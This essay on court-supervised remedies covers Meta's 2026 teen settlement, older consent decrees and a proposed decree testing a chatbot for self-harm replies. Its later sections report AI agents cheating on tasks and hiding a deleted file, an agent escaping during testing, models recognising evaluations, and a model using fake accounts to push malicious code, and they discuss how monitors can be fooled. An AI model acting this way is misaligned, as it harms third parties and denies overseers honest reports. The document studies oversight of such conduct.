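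Nearly all these terms prescribe methods rather than results, so Meta can comply even if teenagers are no happier or move to TikTok. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee who testified for the states, wants "effectiveness obligations" instead, with an independent party measuring the harm young people experience. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes him warning parents that the settlement "addresses but does not solve" the problems.

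To apply the limits, Meta must identify which users are teenagers, and the agreement sets maximum error rates for this. A commercial age-checking method may wrongly classify as adults up to 3% of users aged 13 to 15 and 10% of those aged 16 and 17. If each group had a million users, the method could miss 130,000 teenagers in total. For methods that Meta builds itself, the agreement allows higher error rates and more time. Accredited outside testers must check every method annually.

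These rates leave out teenagers who deliberately fool the check, which some already do by drawing facial hair on themselves (Gioino, 2026, *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*). The agreement deals with evasion separately, by capping the number of attempts and requiring Meta to recheck supposed adults who behave like teenagers. This approach is sensible because no testing company can predict every trick, but the share of teenagers whom Meta treats as adults could be well above the official limit.

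The settlement also sets no limit on how often Meta may misclassify adults as teenagers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects in *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement* (2026) that adults must undergo age checks without getting any benefit. New users whose age has not been assessed within 14 days will get teenage accounts, whatever age they give. Adults whom Meta misclassifies can appeal only to Meta.

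#### The auditor

An independent auditor will check compliance. Meta and a bipartisan committee of up to six attorneys general must agree on the auditor. The auditor can interview staff, examine systems, internal documents and raw data, and take concerns directly to the committee. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding.

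This is much better than the access PwC had under the 2012 order. But Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute pointed out to Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. The public will get summaries, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). A parent who wants to know how often strangers approach children on Instagram may learn no more than before.

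The courts that enter the judgments can enforce or modify them, which should avoid the dispute Meta had with the FTC over who may change an order. A state can go to court without delay if it believes public health or safety requires immediate action. Private parties have no right to enforce the agreement, so a mother who finds that the night block doesn't work can only complain to Meta or to her state. She keeps any claim for harm to her child, and the schools and families already suing keep their claims.

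JURIST reports that most of the obligations last ten years. The time limits, the best-known part of the deal, last only five unless Meta's rivals accept similar rules. The auditor's term is also five years, according to Gioino.

#### Terms that depend on rivals

If only one company restricts teenagers' use, it may lose them to competitors. OpenAI made a similar complaint when Florida asked a court to restrain it alone. Meta's agreement addresses this by tightening Meta's obligations if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all come under equivalent ones. They could do so through settlements, through legislation or voluntarily, with independent audits. Meta would then have to limit teenagers to an hour a day on each app and two hours in total, and extend the night block to run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

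Meta would also pay the states about $5 billion more if its most profitable rivals come to owe them comparable sums during the ten years. Otherwise, Meta keeps the money. The payment therefore depends on whether the states can hold Snap, TikTok and YouTube to similar terms. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) publicly urges TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures. AEI's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* notes that this would reduce Meta's disadvantage from being the only large platform to have them.

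The law professor Matthew Lawrence calls the settlement a Trojan horse. In *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement* (Hendrix, 2026), he says that it steers regulation towards industry self-regulation and could keep out new platforms with a healthier design. If a new app has at least five million American teenage users who average 30 minutes a day on it for four months, Meta's stricter terms lapse unless the app accepts the rules too, but most start-ups would fall below that threshold. Lawrence had spent only an hour with the agreement, and his objection that nobody would monitor Meta's internal data seems mistaken.

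A more serious worry is that state officials now share a financial interest with the company they supervise. If an attorney general settled with TikTok on better but different terms, the state might lose its extra payments from Meta. Still, whatever the states' motives, a rule that covers every large platform would probably protect teenagers more than one that covers only Meta.

#### The payments

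Published totals range from $16.7 billion to $18 billion. PPC Land added up the exhibits:

| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Ten guaranteed annual instalments | $11.66 billion |
| Settlement of older claims about data shared with third parties | $0.46 billion |
| The states' legal costs | $0.08 billion |
| Ten further instalments if rivals accept similar terms | $5.02 billion |
| Maximum | $17.21 billion |

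A separate agreement with Texas brings the total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

These sums are large for the states but modest for Meta. The company earned $59.36 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, or about $650 million a day, so each guaranteed annual instalment equals less than two days of advertising revenue. The day before the settlement, the states showed an Instagram design director a 2023 slide deck he had co-written about responding to regulation. One slide read "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine", according to the Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026). He said he did not remember writing it. If the slide reflects Meta's approach to regulation, the auditor and the threat of contempt matter more than the money.

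#### Was it a good deal?

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, defends the settlement largely for its speed. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) promises changes within months, whereas a verdict would have led to appeals. Supporters can also point to how much Meta conceded. Judges have been suspicious of laws that restrict what minors can read or watch, so they might well have refused to order a two-hour limit.

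EFF sees the same concession as a danger. Meta promised to keep teenagers from seeing content that its own rules class as inappropriate, and it has used those rules to remove information about abortion medication. A state can now threaten to enforce that promise, and Meta has given up its free speech defence. The states would have to rely on Meta's own standards, which limits them somewhat, but a cautious company might still remove too much to avoid a dispute.

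Other critics think the agreement changes too little. The advocacy group Fairplay wanted recommendation algorithms off by default, and Meetali Jain, director of Tech Justice Law, says the deal doesn't disrupt the personalisation Meta's business depends on. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) makes a similar complaint about Meta's data practices. Two months after the settlement, nearly every state attorney general urged Congress to pass further protections for minors online, according to Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*.

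New Mexico is not part of the settlement and had already taken Meta to trial on its own. A jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in March 2026, and a judge added $567 million in August. The total is roughly $440 per resident, while the multistate settlement is worth at most about $60 per resident of the participating states. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Gioino that he had also won a ban on romantic and sexualised AI chatbot conversations with minors, which the settlement lacks. But Swift (2026) reports that New Mexico could not get an independent auditor. The states that settled gave up money and some protections but got a much better way of finding out whether Meta complies.

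### The decrees compared

| Order | Who checks | What they check | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2002 | Three experts, chosen by both sides | Whether rivals could use the protocols, among other duties | Five years, extended to eight and a half |
| Facebook, 2012 | Assessor hired by Facebook, with FTC approval | Privacy controls, largely as managers described them | 20 years, replaced after eight |
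| Facebook, 2020 | Assessor approved by the FTC | Privacy controls, through independent tests | 20 years |
| Google, 2025 | Committee of experts without close ties to Google or rivals | Sharing of search data, with privacy safeguards | Six years |
| Meta, 2026 | Auditor agreed by Meta and the states | Age checks, time limits and other changes for teenagers | Ten years, five for the time limits |

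Breaches have so far led to more supervision. Microsoft received extra years of supervision for its lateness, and Facebook received a stricter order along with the $5 billion penalty for its violation. Such outcomes are likely because judges and regulators can hardly close these companies, but a company that expects a breach to bring only a longer decree has less reason to comply.

### What earlier remedies suggest

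Chapman and colleagues systematically reviewed nearly 100 remedies, looking for patterns across FTC consent decrees, public health litigation over products such as tobacco and opioids, civil rights settlements and earlier technology cases. They then tested their findings in interviews and at a workshop with state attorneys general, plaintiffs' lawyers, technologists and academics.

They recommend three kinds of remedy. Harm prevention changes the product, for example by making default settings safer or deleting unlawfully obtained data. Harm mitigation helps users avoid or report problems. Governance changes how the company makes decisions and lets outsiders check them. They argue that an order needs all three. Meta's agreement has some of each: hidden like counts, a deadline for answering reports, and the auditor.

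Employee training and user consent requirements are common measures that may underperform. Training on its own does little if managers still reward growth. When an order requires a company to get users' consent before it uses or shares their data for targeting, most people click through the requests, so the company can satisfy the order and carry on much as before.

The universal holdout experiment is probably the most useful of the governance measures for judging whether a decree works. The company leaves a random group of users out of its product changes and compares them with everyone else. Suppose Meta withheld the 60- and 90-minute interruptions from 1% of teenagers. If those teenagers used Instagram for 95 minutes a day and the rest for 94, the interruptions would be almost worthless, however reliably Meta displayed them. The drawback is that some teenagers go without a protection that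 might have helped them.

The review is a better guide to what lawyers and experts think works than to what has been proved to work. Almost no decree has a comparison group like those researchers built for schools and prisons. One of the three organisations behind the review, Tech Justice Law, also sues AI companies, and the workshop drew heavily on people who bring such cases. The review found that lasting reform typically combined an injunction with damages, but this could partly reflect the strength of those cases, because plaintiffs with strong evidence tend to win both.

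### OpenAI's undertakings

Google and Meta also develop AI models, but the orders binding them mainly concern search and social media. The closest thing to a decree over how a developer builds and releases its models is a set of undertakings that OpenAI gave the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a public purpose as well as profit. Both attorneys general oversee charities and could have sued to stop the change.

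In return for the attorneys general not objecting, OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would keep control of the company and appoint its directors. On safety and security, the directors must consider only the nonprofit's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a model's release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but is not a member of that board. OpenAI also promised to notify the attorneys general of major changes to its governance.

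OpenAI's own people hold the power to halt a release, which on paper is stronger than any power Microsoft's committee or Meta's auditor has. Apart from Kolter, every member of the nonprofit's board also sat on the company's board when OpenAI made the undertakings. No judge entered the undertakings as an order, so a breach would not be contempt, and an attorney general would have to bring a new case. The power to halt a release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because that agent escaped during testing.

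### Monitors by statute

A consent decree requires a company that is willing to settle, and an injunction requires a plaintiff who has won or is likely to win. In 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, began pushing for a third route, a state law that would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and monitorship on companies whose chatbots participate in criminal activity, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. He has accused OpenAI of facilitating the shooting at Florida State University.

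Such a law would let the legislature decide, before any dispute arose, who chooses the monitor, who pays and what the monitor may see. A developer could no longer negotiate for a weak monitor when settling a lawsuit, as Facebook arguably did in 2012. Defining what triggers the law would be difficult. A chatbot that helps someone plan an attack might count as participating in a crime, but so might one that tells a fugitive the train times, and a court would have to decide what the developer needed to know for the law to apply. The law would not cover the Small error case, and it might not cover Self-harm unless the state's criminal code made encouraging suicide a crime.

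## Whether a court could supervise a model developer

No court has yet supervised how a developer builds and releases general purpose models. The argument for doing so rests on six premises:

1. The harm comes from how the developer works, not from a single act.
2. Damages and one-off orders will not end it.
3. Someone can measure whether the developer is complying.
4. An independent body can check the measurements.
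5. The court has a sanction that it would actually use.
6. Supervision has a point at which it ends.

A court has no reason to supervise a model developer if the harm came from a single act or a simpler order would end it. Supervision probably won't work if nobody can measure compliance, check it, punish failure or say when the supervision should end.

### Is the company at fault, or one model?

A harmful reply can come from one bad update, like the one to GPT-4o that OpenAI reversed within days. A decree lasting years would have added little in that case. To justify supervision, a plaintiff should show a more persistent problem, such as the same failure in several versions, warnings that managers ignored, or release dates that left no time for testing.

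Comparisons between companies can help a court. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five runs of each variant. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report it.

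| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates, which suggests that a company's methods matter. But Google's models differ from one another far more than its best one differs from OpenAI's, so a bad result for one model is weak evidence about the whole company. If a developer kept selling a model that failed far more often than its others, a plaintiff could argue that the developer was at fault for releasing it. These figures would be relevant to the Agent case, but they don't measure how the same models answer a suicidal teenager.

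### Would a simpler order be enough?

Chapman and colleagues conclude from their review of earlier remedies that damages alone are unlikely to make users safer. That doesn't show that supervision is needed, because a judge could combine damages with an ordinary injunction. In prison cases such as the one in Arkansas, the most detailed orders usually followed simpler ones that officials had failed to obey.

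The hardest premise to prove against a developer is currently that an ordinary injunction would not work. The families' leading cases against Character Technologies ended in settlements, so no judge could find out whether an injunction would have worked. A court that imposed supervision without such proof would be assuming that the developer would disobey an injunction. However, a developer can agree to supervision without such proof, as Meta did when it accepted an auditor without a finding that it had broken any earlier promise to the states involved.

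### How far schools and prisons are a guide

Like a prison system, a developer has to keep operating while it changes. In both cases, most of the people an order would affect are not in court, and the defendant knows much more about its own operations than the judge does. Supervised prisons and schools improved more when the court had allies in government and the required changes were funded. A large developer has the money, but its managers may not want to help the court.

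The comparison also fails because a developer can stop serving minors or leave a state altogether, whereas a state can't stop running prisons. The option to withdraw gives the developer bargaining power with a judge who wants to keep a useful product available. Withdrawing would also end the harm from that product, though some teenagers might move to a chatbot that nobody supervises.

Models also change much faster than prisons do. Gray Swan lists three Gemini 4 models dated November 10, 12 and 18, 2026. A monitor who reported once a year, as many prison monitors could reasonably do, would often describe models that few people still used.

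In the school and prison cases, pupils and prisoners were enforcing constitutional rights, which gave judges strong grounds for overriding elected officials. A family suing a developer usually relies on negligence or consumer protection law, while the developer invokes the Constitution to defend its speech. A judge therefore has less authority to issue an ambitious order than the judges in the school cases had.

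A court supervising a model developer could measure results more easily than one supervising a jail. An expert can send a model the same message a thousand times, then change one word and send it again, but nobody can rerun a night in a jail with a different guard on duty. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran over 12 days in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to get models to break their rules, and about 2.8% of the attempts succeeded.

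### What 300,000 tests can prove

Suppose an expert runs 300,000 independent tests and the model passes them all. If the true failure rate were 1 in 100,000, the chance of passing every test would be 0.99999^300,000, or about 5%. The expert can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 100,000. When a model passes every test, dividing three by the number of tests gives approximately the 95% upper limit on its failure rate.

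If people hold a billion conversations a day with a model, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 allows up to 10,000 failures a day. Showing that there are fewer than ten a day would take 300 million tests without a failure.

Choosing the right conversations to test helps more than running more tests. Suppose minors discuss suicide with the chatbot in 100,000 conversations a week. The expert would expect to find about four of these in a random sample of 300,000 from the week's seven billion conversations. If all 300,000 tests imitate such conversations and the model passes every one, the same arithmetic gives an upper limit of about one harmful conversation of this kind a week.

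The tests must also be independent. An expert who writes 300 scripts and runs each 1,000 times has 300,000 results but has tested only 300 situations. If none fails, the expert can conclude only that no more than about 1% of situations cause failures (three divided by 300), a much weaker conclusion than 300,000 independent tests would support.

Software has to grade most of the answers, and it makes mistakes. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats its own counts of cheating as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases. If a grader catches only half of the failures, finding none in 300,000 tests shows that the failure rate is below 1 in 50,000, not 1 in 100,000. If the grader also wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, it will produce about 300 false alarms, which a few clinicians could read in a week.

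### Why a perfect score can mislead

All of this assumes the model behaves in tests as it does in real use. A test of ten messages may miss a fault that appears only after months of nightly conversation, when the chatbot has stored memories of the user and the teenager has come to depend on it. Scripts written by adults may also lack the slang and spelling mistakes that cause a model to respond badly.

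A model may be able to detect that it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars used simple software to detect the official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only while the test was running. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Training can produce similar behaviour in a language model by accident, without anyone writing software for it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

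A judge would have little chance of settling a recent dispute between Anthropic and AISI, since these two organisations know most about the question and still disagree. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access switched on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one of them, it used fake accounts to press a developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because the models were better trained or because they recognised the test.

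A developer can also train a model on the test, deliberately or not. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason. But a hosted model receives every question through the developer's servers, so the developer could find the items afterwards. A monitor therefore needs new items for each round. NIST, the American standards agency, has found a related problem in which an agent passes a test by obtaining information the test's designers did not mean it to have.

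The best protection against misleading test results is to compare them with real use. Researchers exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests by measuring its cars' exhaust on ordinary roads. A monitor could check a sample of real conversations with names removed, although some, such as teenagers' conversations about suicide, would still be extremely private. To limit the intrusion, software could screen the sample and pass only suspicious conversations to a person.

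Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 of its own transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three break-ins by its models. While preparing material for an outside evaluator, the company came across a set of transcripts that this search had missed, and found a fourth break-in among them. This is a good argument for having an outside evaluator. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to review.

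### What outside evaluators have been able to see

That evaluator was METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests leading models. Its work for Anthropic in late 2026 is the best available evidence on whether an independent body could check a developer under a court decree.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which models pursue goals their developer did not intend. The three METR researchers worked only from the company's internal report. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After reading examples that Anthropic had withheld from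 the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a judge who read only the public version would have had too favourable an impression.

Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted that review but did neither, and it then began to give METR more access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that from October 2026, six METR staff could use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis.

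The next reviews showed both the value of this access and its limits. Anthropic said in its public report that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just under two and described a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A developer under a decree with a numerical limit would be similarly tempted to report that it was below the limit without mentioning how close it was.

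METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted from the public version a majority of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that evidence was missing. A court could improve on this, because judges routinely read trade secrets that they keep out of the public record.

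METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside companies, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. All of these arrangements were voluntary. They show that competent outsiders can learn a good deal from a cooperative developer, but a court would be supervising a developer that had just been sued, which might cooperate less.

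### Staff who talk to outsiders

A monitor can rarely tell from documents where to look, and so depends on employees who are willing to talk. Employees' contact with outsiders can end in a dispute, as OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, shows.

OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that Korbak says the company told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, which he says was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI, and according to the researchers' letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

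OpenAI says instead that an investigation found the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not explain in detail what they had done. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) adds that the researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, among others, and warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

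Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared. A company may legitimately fire someone for leaking secrets, but it could also use a leak as a pretext. Either way, other employees now have reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator. A decree could reduce the uncertainty by stating what staff may give the monitor, forbidding the company to punish them for it, and sending disputes to the judge before anyone loses a job.

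### A sanction the judge would use

A judge is unlikely to order a developer to shut down a model that hundreds of millions of people use, and the developer knows it. Fines are a more credible threat, but a court could easily set them too low. If better safeguards would cost the developer $50 million a year, it would save money by paying a fine of $100,000 a day, which comes to $36.5 million a year.

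The judge could instead stop the developer from offering new versions to minors until they pass the monitor's tests. This would cost the developer more as competitors improved, and it would take nothing away from existing users. But it wouldn't help if the version already in service were the dangerous one, so the judge also needs the option of restricting what minors can do with the chatbot. A court-ordered restriction might not survive a First Amendment challenge, but a developer could agree to one in a consent decree.

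### When supervision should end

Some court decrees governing prisons have lasted for decades, partly because nobody defined success at the start. A court can also end supervision too early, because good results may last only as long as the supervision does. And if one of a developer's models meets the court's standard, that is weak evidence that the next will, since it may behave quite differently.

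A sensible court would therefore wait for several successful rounds and more than one new model before easing its supervision. It could then withdraw gradually, as has happened with medical care in California's prisons.

### A decree for the Self-harm case

Suppose a state attorney general sues the developer of the chatbot that encouraged a teenager to harm himself, and the parties agree to a decree. It might contain these terms:

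| Term | What it would provide |
|---|---|
| Goal | The developer must prevent the chatbot from encouraging minors to harm themselves, while still letting them talk about suicide. |
| Metric | In tests that imitate minors at risk, at most one conversation in 10,000 may be harmful. A conversation is harmful if the chatbot gives a method, praises self-harm or discourages the user from seeking help. It may refuse to talk in at most two in 100. |
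| Sampling | Every quarter, the monitor runs 300,000 new conversations of varied length through ordinary accounts. The developer passes with 20 or fewer harmful ones and fails with 40 or more. Any number in between requires another round. The monitor also checks a sample of real conversations. |
| Access | The monitor may see internal tests, incident reports and unreleased versions, and may question any employee. The developer may not punish anyone for answering. |
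| New versions | The developer gives 14 days' notice of any material change, and the new version must pass a round before minors can use it. Urgent safety fixes can go out at once, with notice within 24 hours. |
| Sanctions | After one failed round, the developer must submit a plan to correct the problem. After two in a row, it pays a rising daily fine and may not offer minors new versions. After three, the judge may suspend minors' open-ended conversations. Hiding evidence or tampering with tests is contempt at once. |
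| Review | After a year, the judge hears both sides and the monitor on whether the metric still matches the harm. |
| End | The decree ends after two years if the developer has passed the last four quarterly rounds and released at least two new models that passed. Otherwise, the judge may extend it a year at a time, up to five years in total. |

The thresholds of 20 and 40 allow for chance. A chatbot that failed at exactly the permitted rate would produce an average of 30 harmful conversations in 300,000, with about a 4% chance of producing 20 or fewer and a 5% chance of producing 40 or more. A developer must therefore do better than the limit to pass reliably, but one that only meets the limit will rarely fail by bad luck. Even if each conversation cost $1 to run and grade, a round would cost $300,000, a trivial expense for a large developer.

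Any permitted rate above zero is uncomfortable, but the developer would be certain to exceed a limit of zero, so that limit would give it no reason to halve the number of harmful conversations. The judge could tighten the limit at the annual review if the tests showed that the developer or a competitor could do better.

Without the limit on refusals, a chatbot could pass by ending every difficult conversation. Clinicians would have to decide when a refusal was the right answer, and they will sometimes disagree. Chapman and colleagues also recommend that an independent body survey users, which could reveal whether teenagers found the chatbot's replies helpful or stopped confiding in it.

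The test scripts must stay secret, but a court order has to tell the defendant what would breach it. The order could attach the full grading instructions and several hundred sample conversations, and keep only the test scripts private. The developer could then build its own version of the test and would know roughly how it would do on the real one.

Deciding which changes are material is hard because developers adjust their systems constantly. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes a "material-model-change trigger" for government agencies that use AI, to establish when an update amounts to amending a rule. He would also have agencies keep a dossier on each system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. For a chatbot, the decree could list the material changes: new weights, a new system prompt about self-harm, a longer memory of past conversations, or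 a weaker filter. Urgent fixes are exempt from the 14-day wait because a new model may be safer than the one it replaces.

### Objections to the decree

Judges are generalists, and few of them could explain how fine-tuning works. Caputo describes a similar problem in the 19th century, when legislatures let expert commissions regulate railway rates because neither legislatures nor courts could act quickly or skilfully enough. Judges still struggled to follow technical disputes even when experts did the regulating. Justice John Paul Stevens said while the Supreme Court was discussing a pollution case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

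The decree partly answers this objection because the judge decides only whether the tests were fair and whether the developer passed them, not which training method to use. Caputo similarly suggests that courts reviewing agencies should ask whether the agencies have properly audited their AI, instead of trusting the agencies' expertise. The objection still holds in part because a developer has a limited number of safety engineers. If the decree pulls them away from other work, such as preventing help with biological weapons, nobody in court will be responsible for noticing. This is a good reason to supervise one narrow harm instead of "safety" in general.

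A decree could also freeze the technology. An order to use a particular filter would soon be obsolete, so this decree sets a result instead. But the metric for that result can become obsolete too. If teenagers start talking to voice companions that remember years of their lives, a test based on 300,000 typed conversations may measure the wrong thing. The review after a year helps only if the judge is willing to change a test that the developer has learned to pass, and the developer will object that it agreed to the old one.

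Monitors may become too close to the companies they check. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is neither independent enough nor large enough to restrain Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Under the stricter rules for accountants, an auditor who had lived with or dated someone at the client would generally have a conflict of interest.

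A decree would stop the developer from revoking the monitor's authority, because only the judge could dismiss the monitor. The developer could pay the monitor's fees through the court, and the monitor could agree not to work for any developer for several years afterwards. A second laboratory could repeat some of the tests each year without knowing the first results. Social ties are harder to deal with. Few people have the necessary skills, and many of them have worked for a developer, hope to work for one, or have friends who do. A numerical test with published results at least makes it harder for a friendly monitor to overlook a failure.

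The last objection is that a judge and an attorney general would be imposing a testing regime that no legislature has voted for. State legislatures have considered AI safety and mostly chosen to require disclosure. Other developers would probably adopt the same standard for fear of being sued next, although they had no say in it. OpenAI made a similar complaint about Florida's much broader request.

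The decree would bind only a developer that had consented to it in a lawsuit under existing law. Legislatures also have more control here than in the school and prison cases, which rested on the Constitution, because they can change consumer protection law, and a court must then reconsider any continuing order based on it. The objection is stronger when the attorneys general of many states negotiate one national decree, because no single legislature could then undo it. It also grows stronger as the terms go further beyond the original harm. A limit on how often a chatbot encourages teenagers to hurt themselves is close to what any court would have to decide in the lawsuit anyway, while a ban on training larger models is a decision about the future of an industry.
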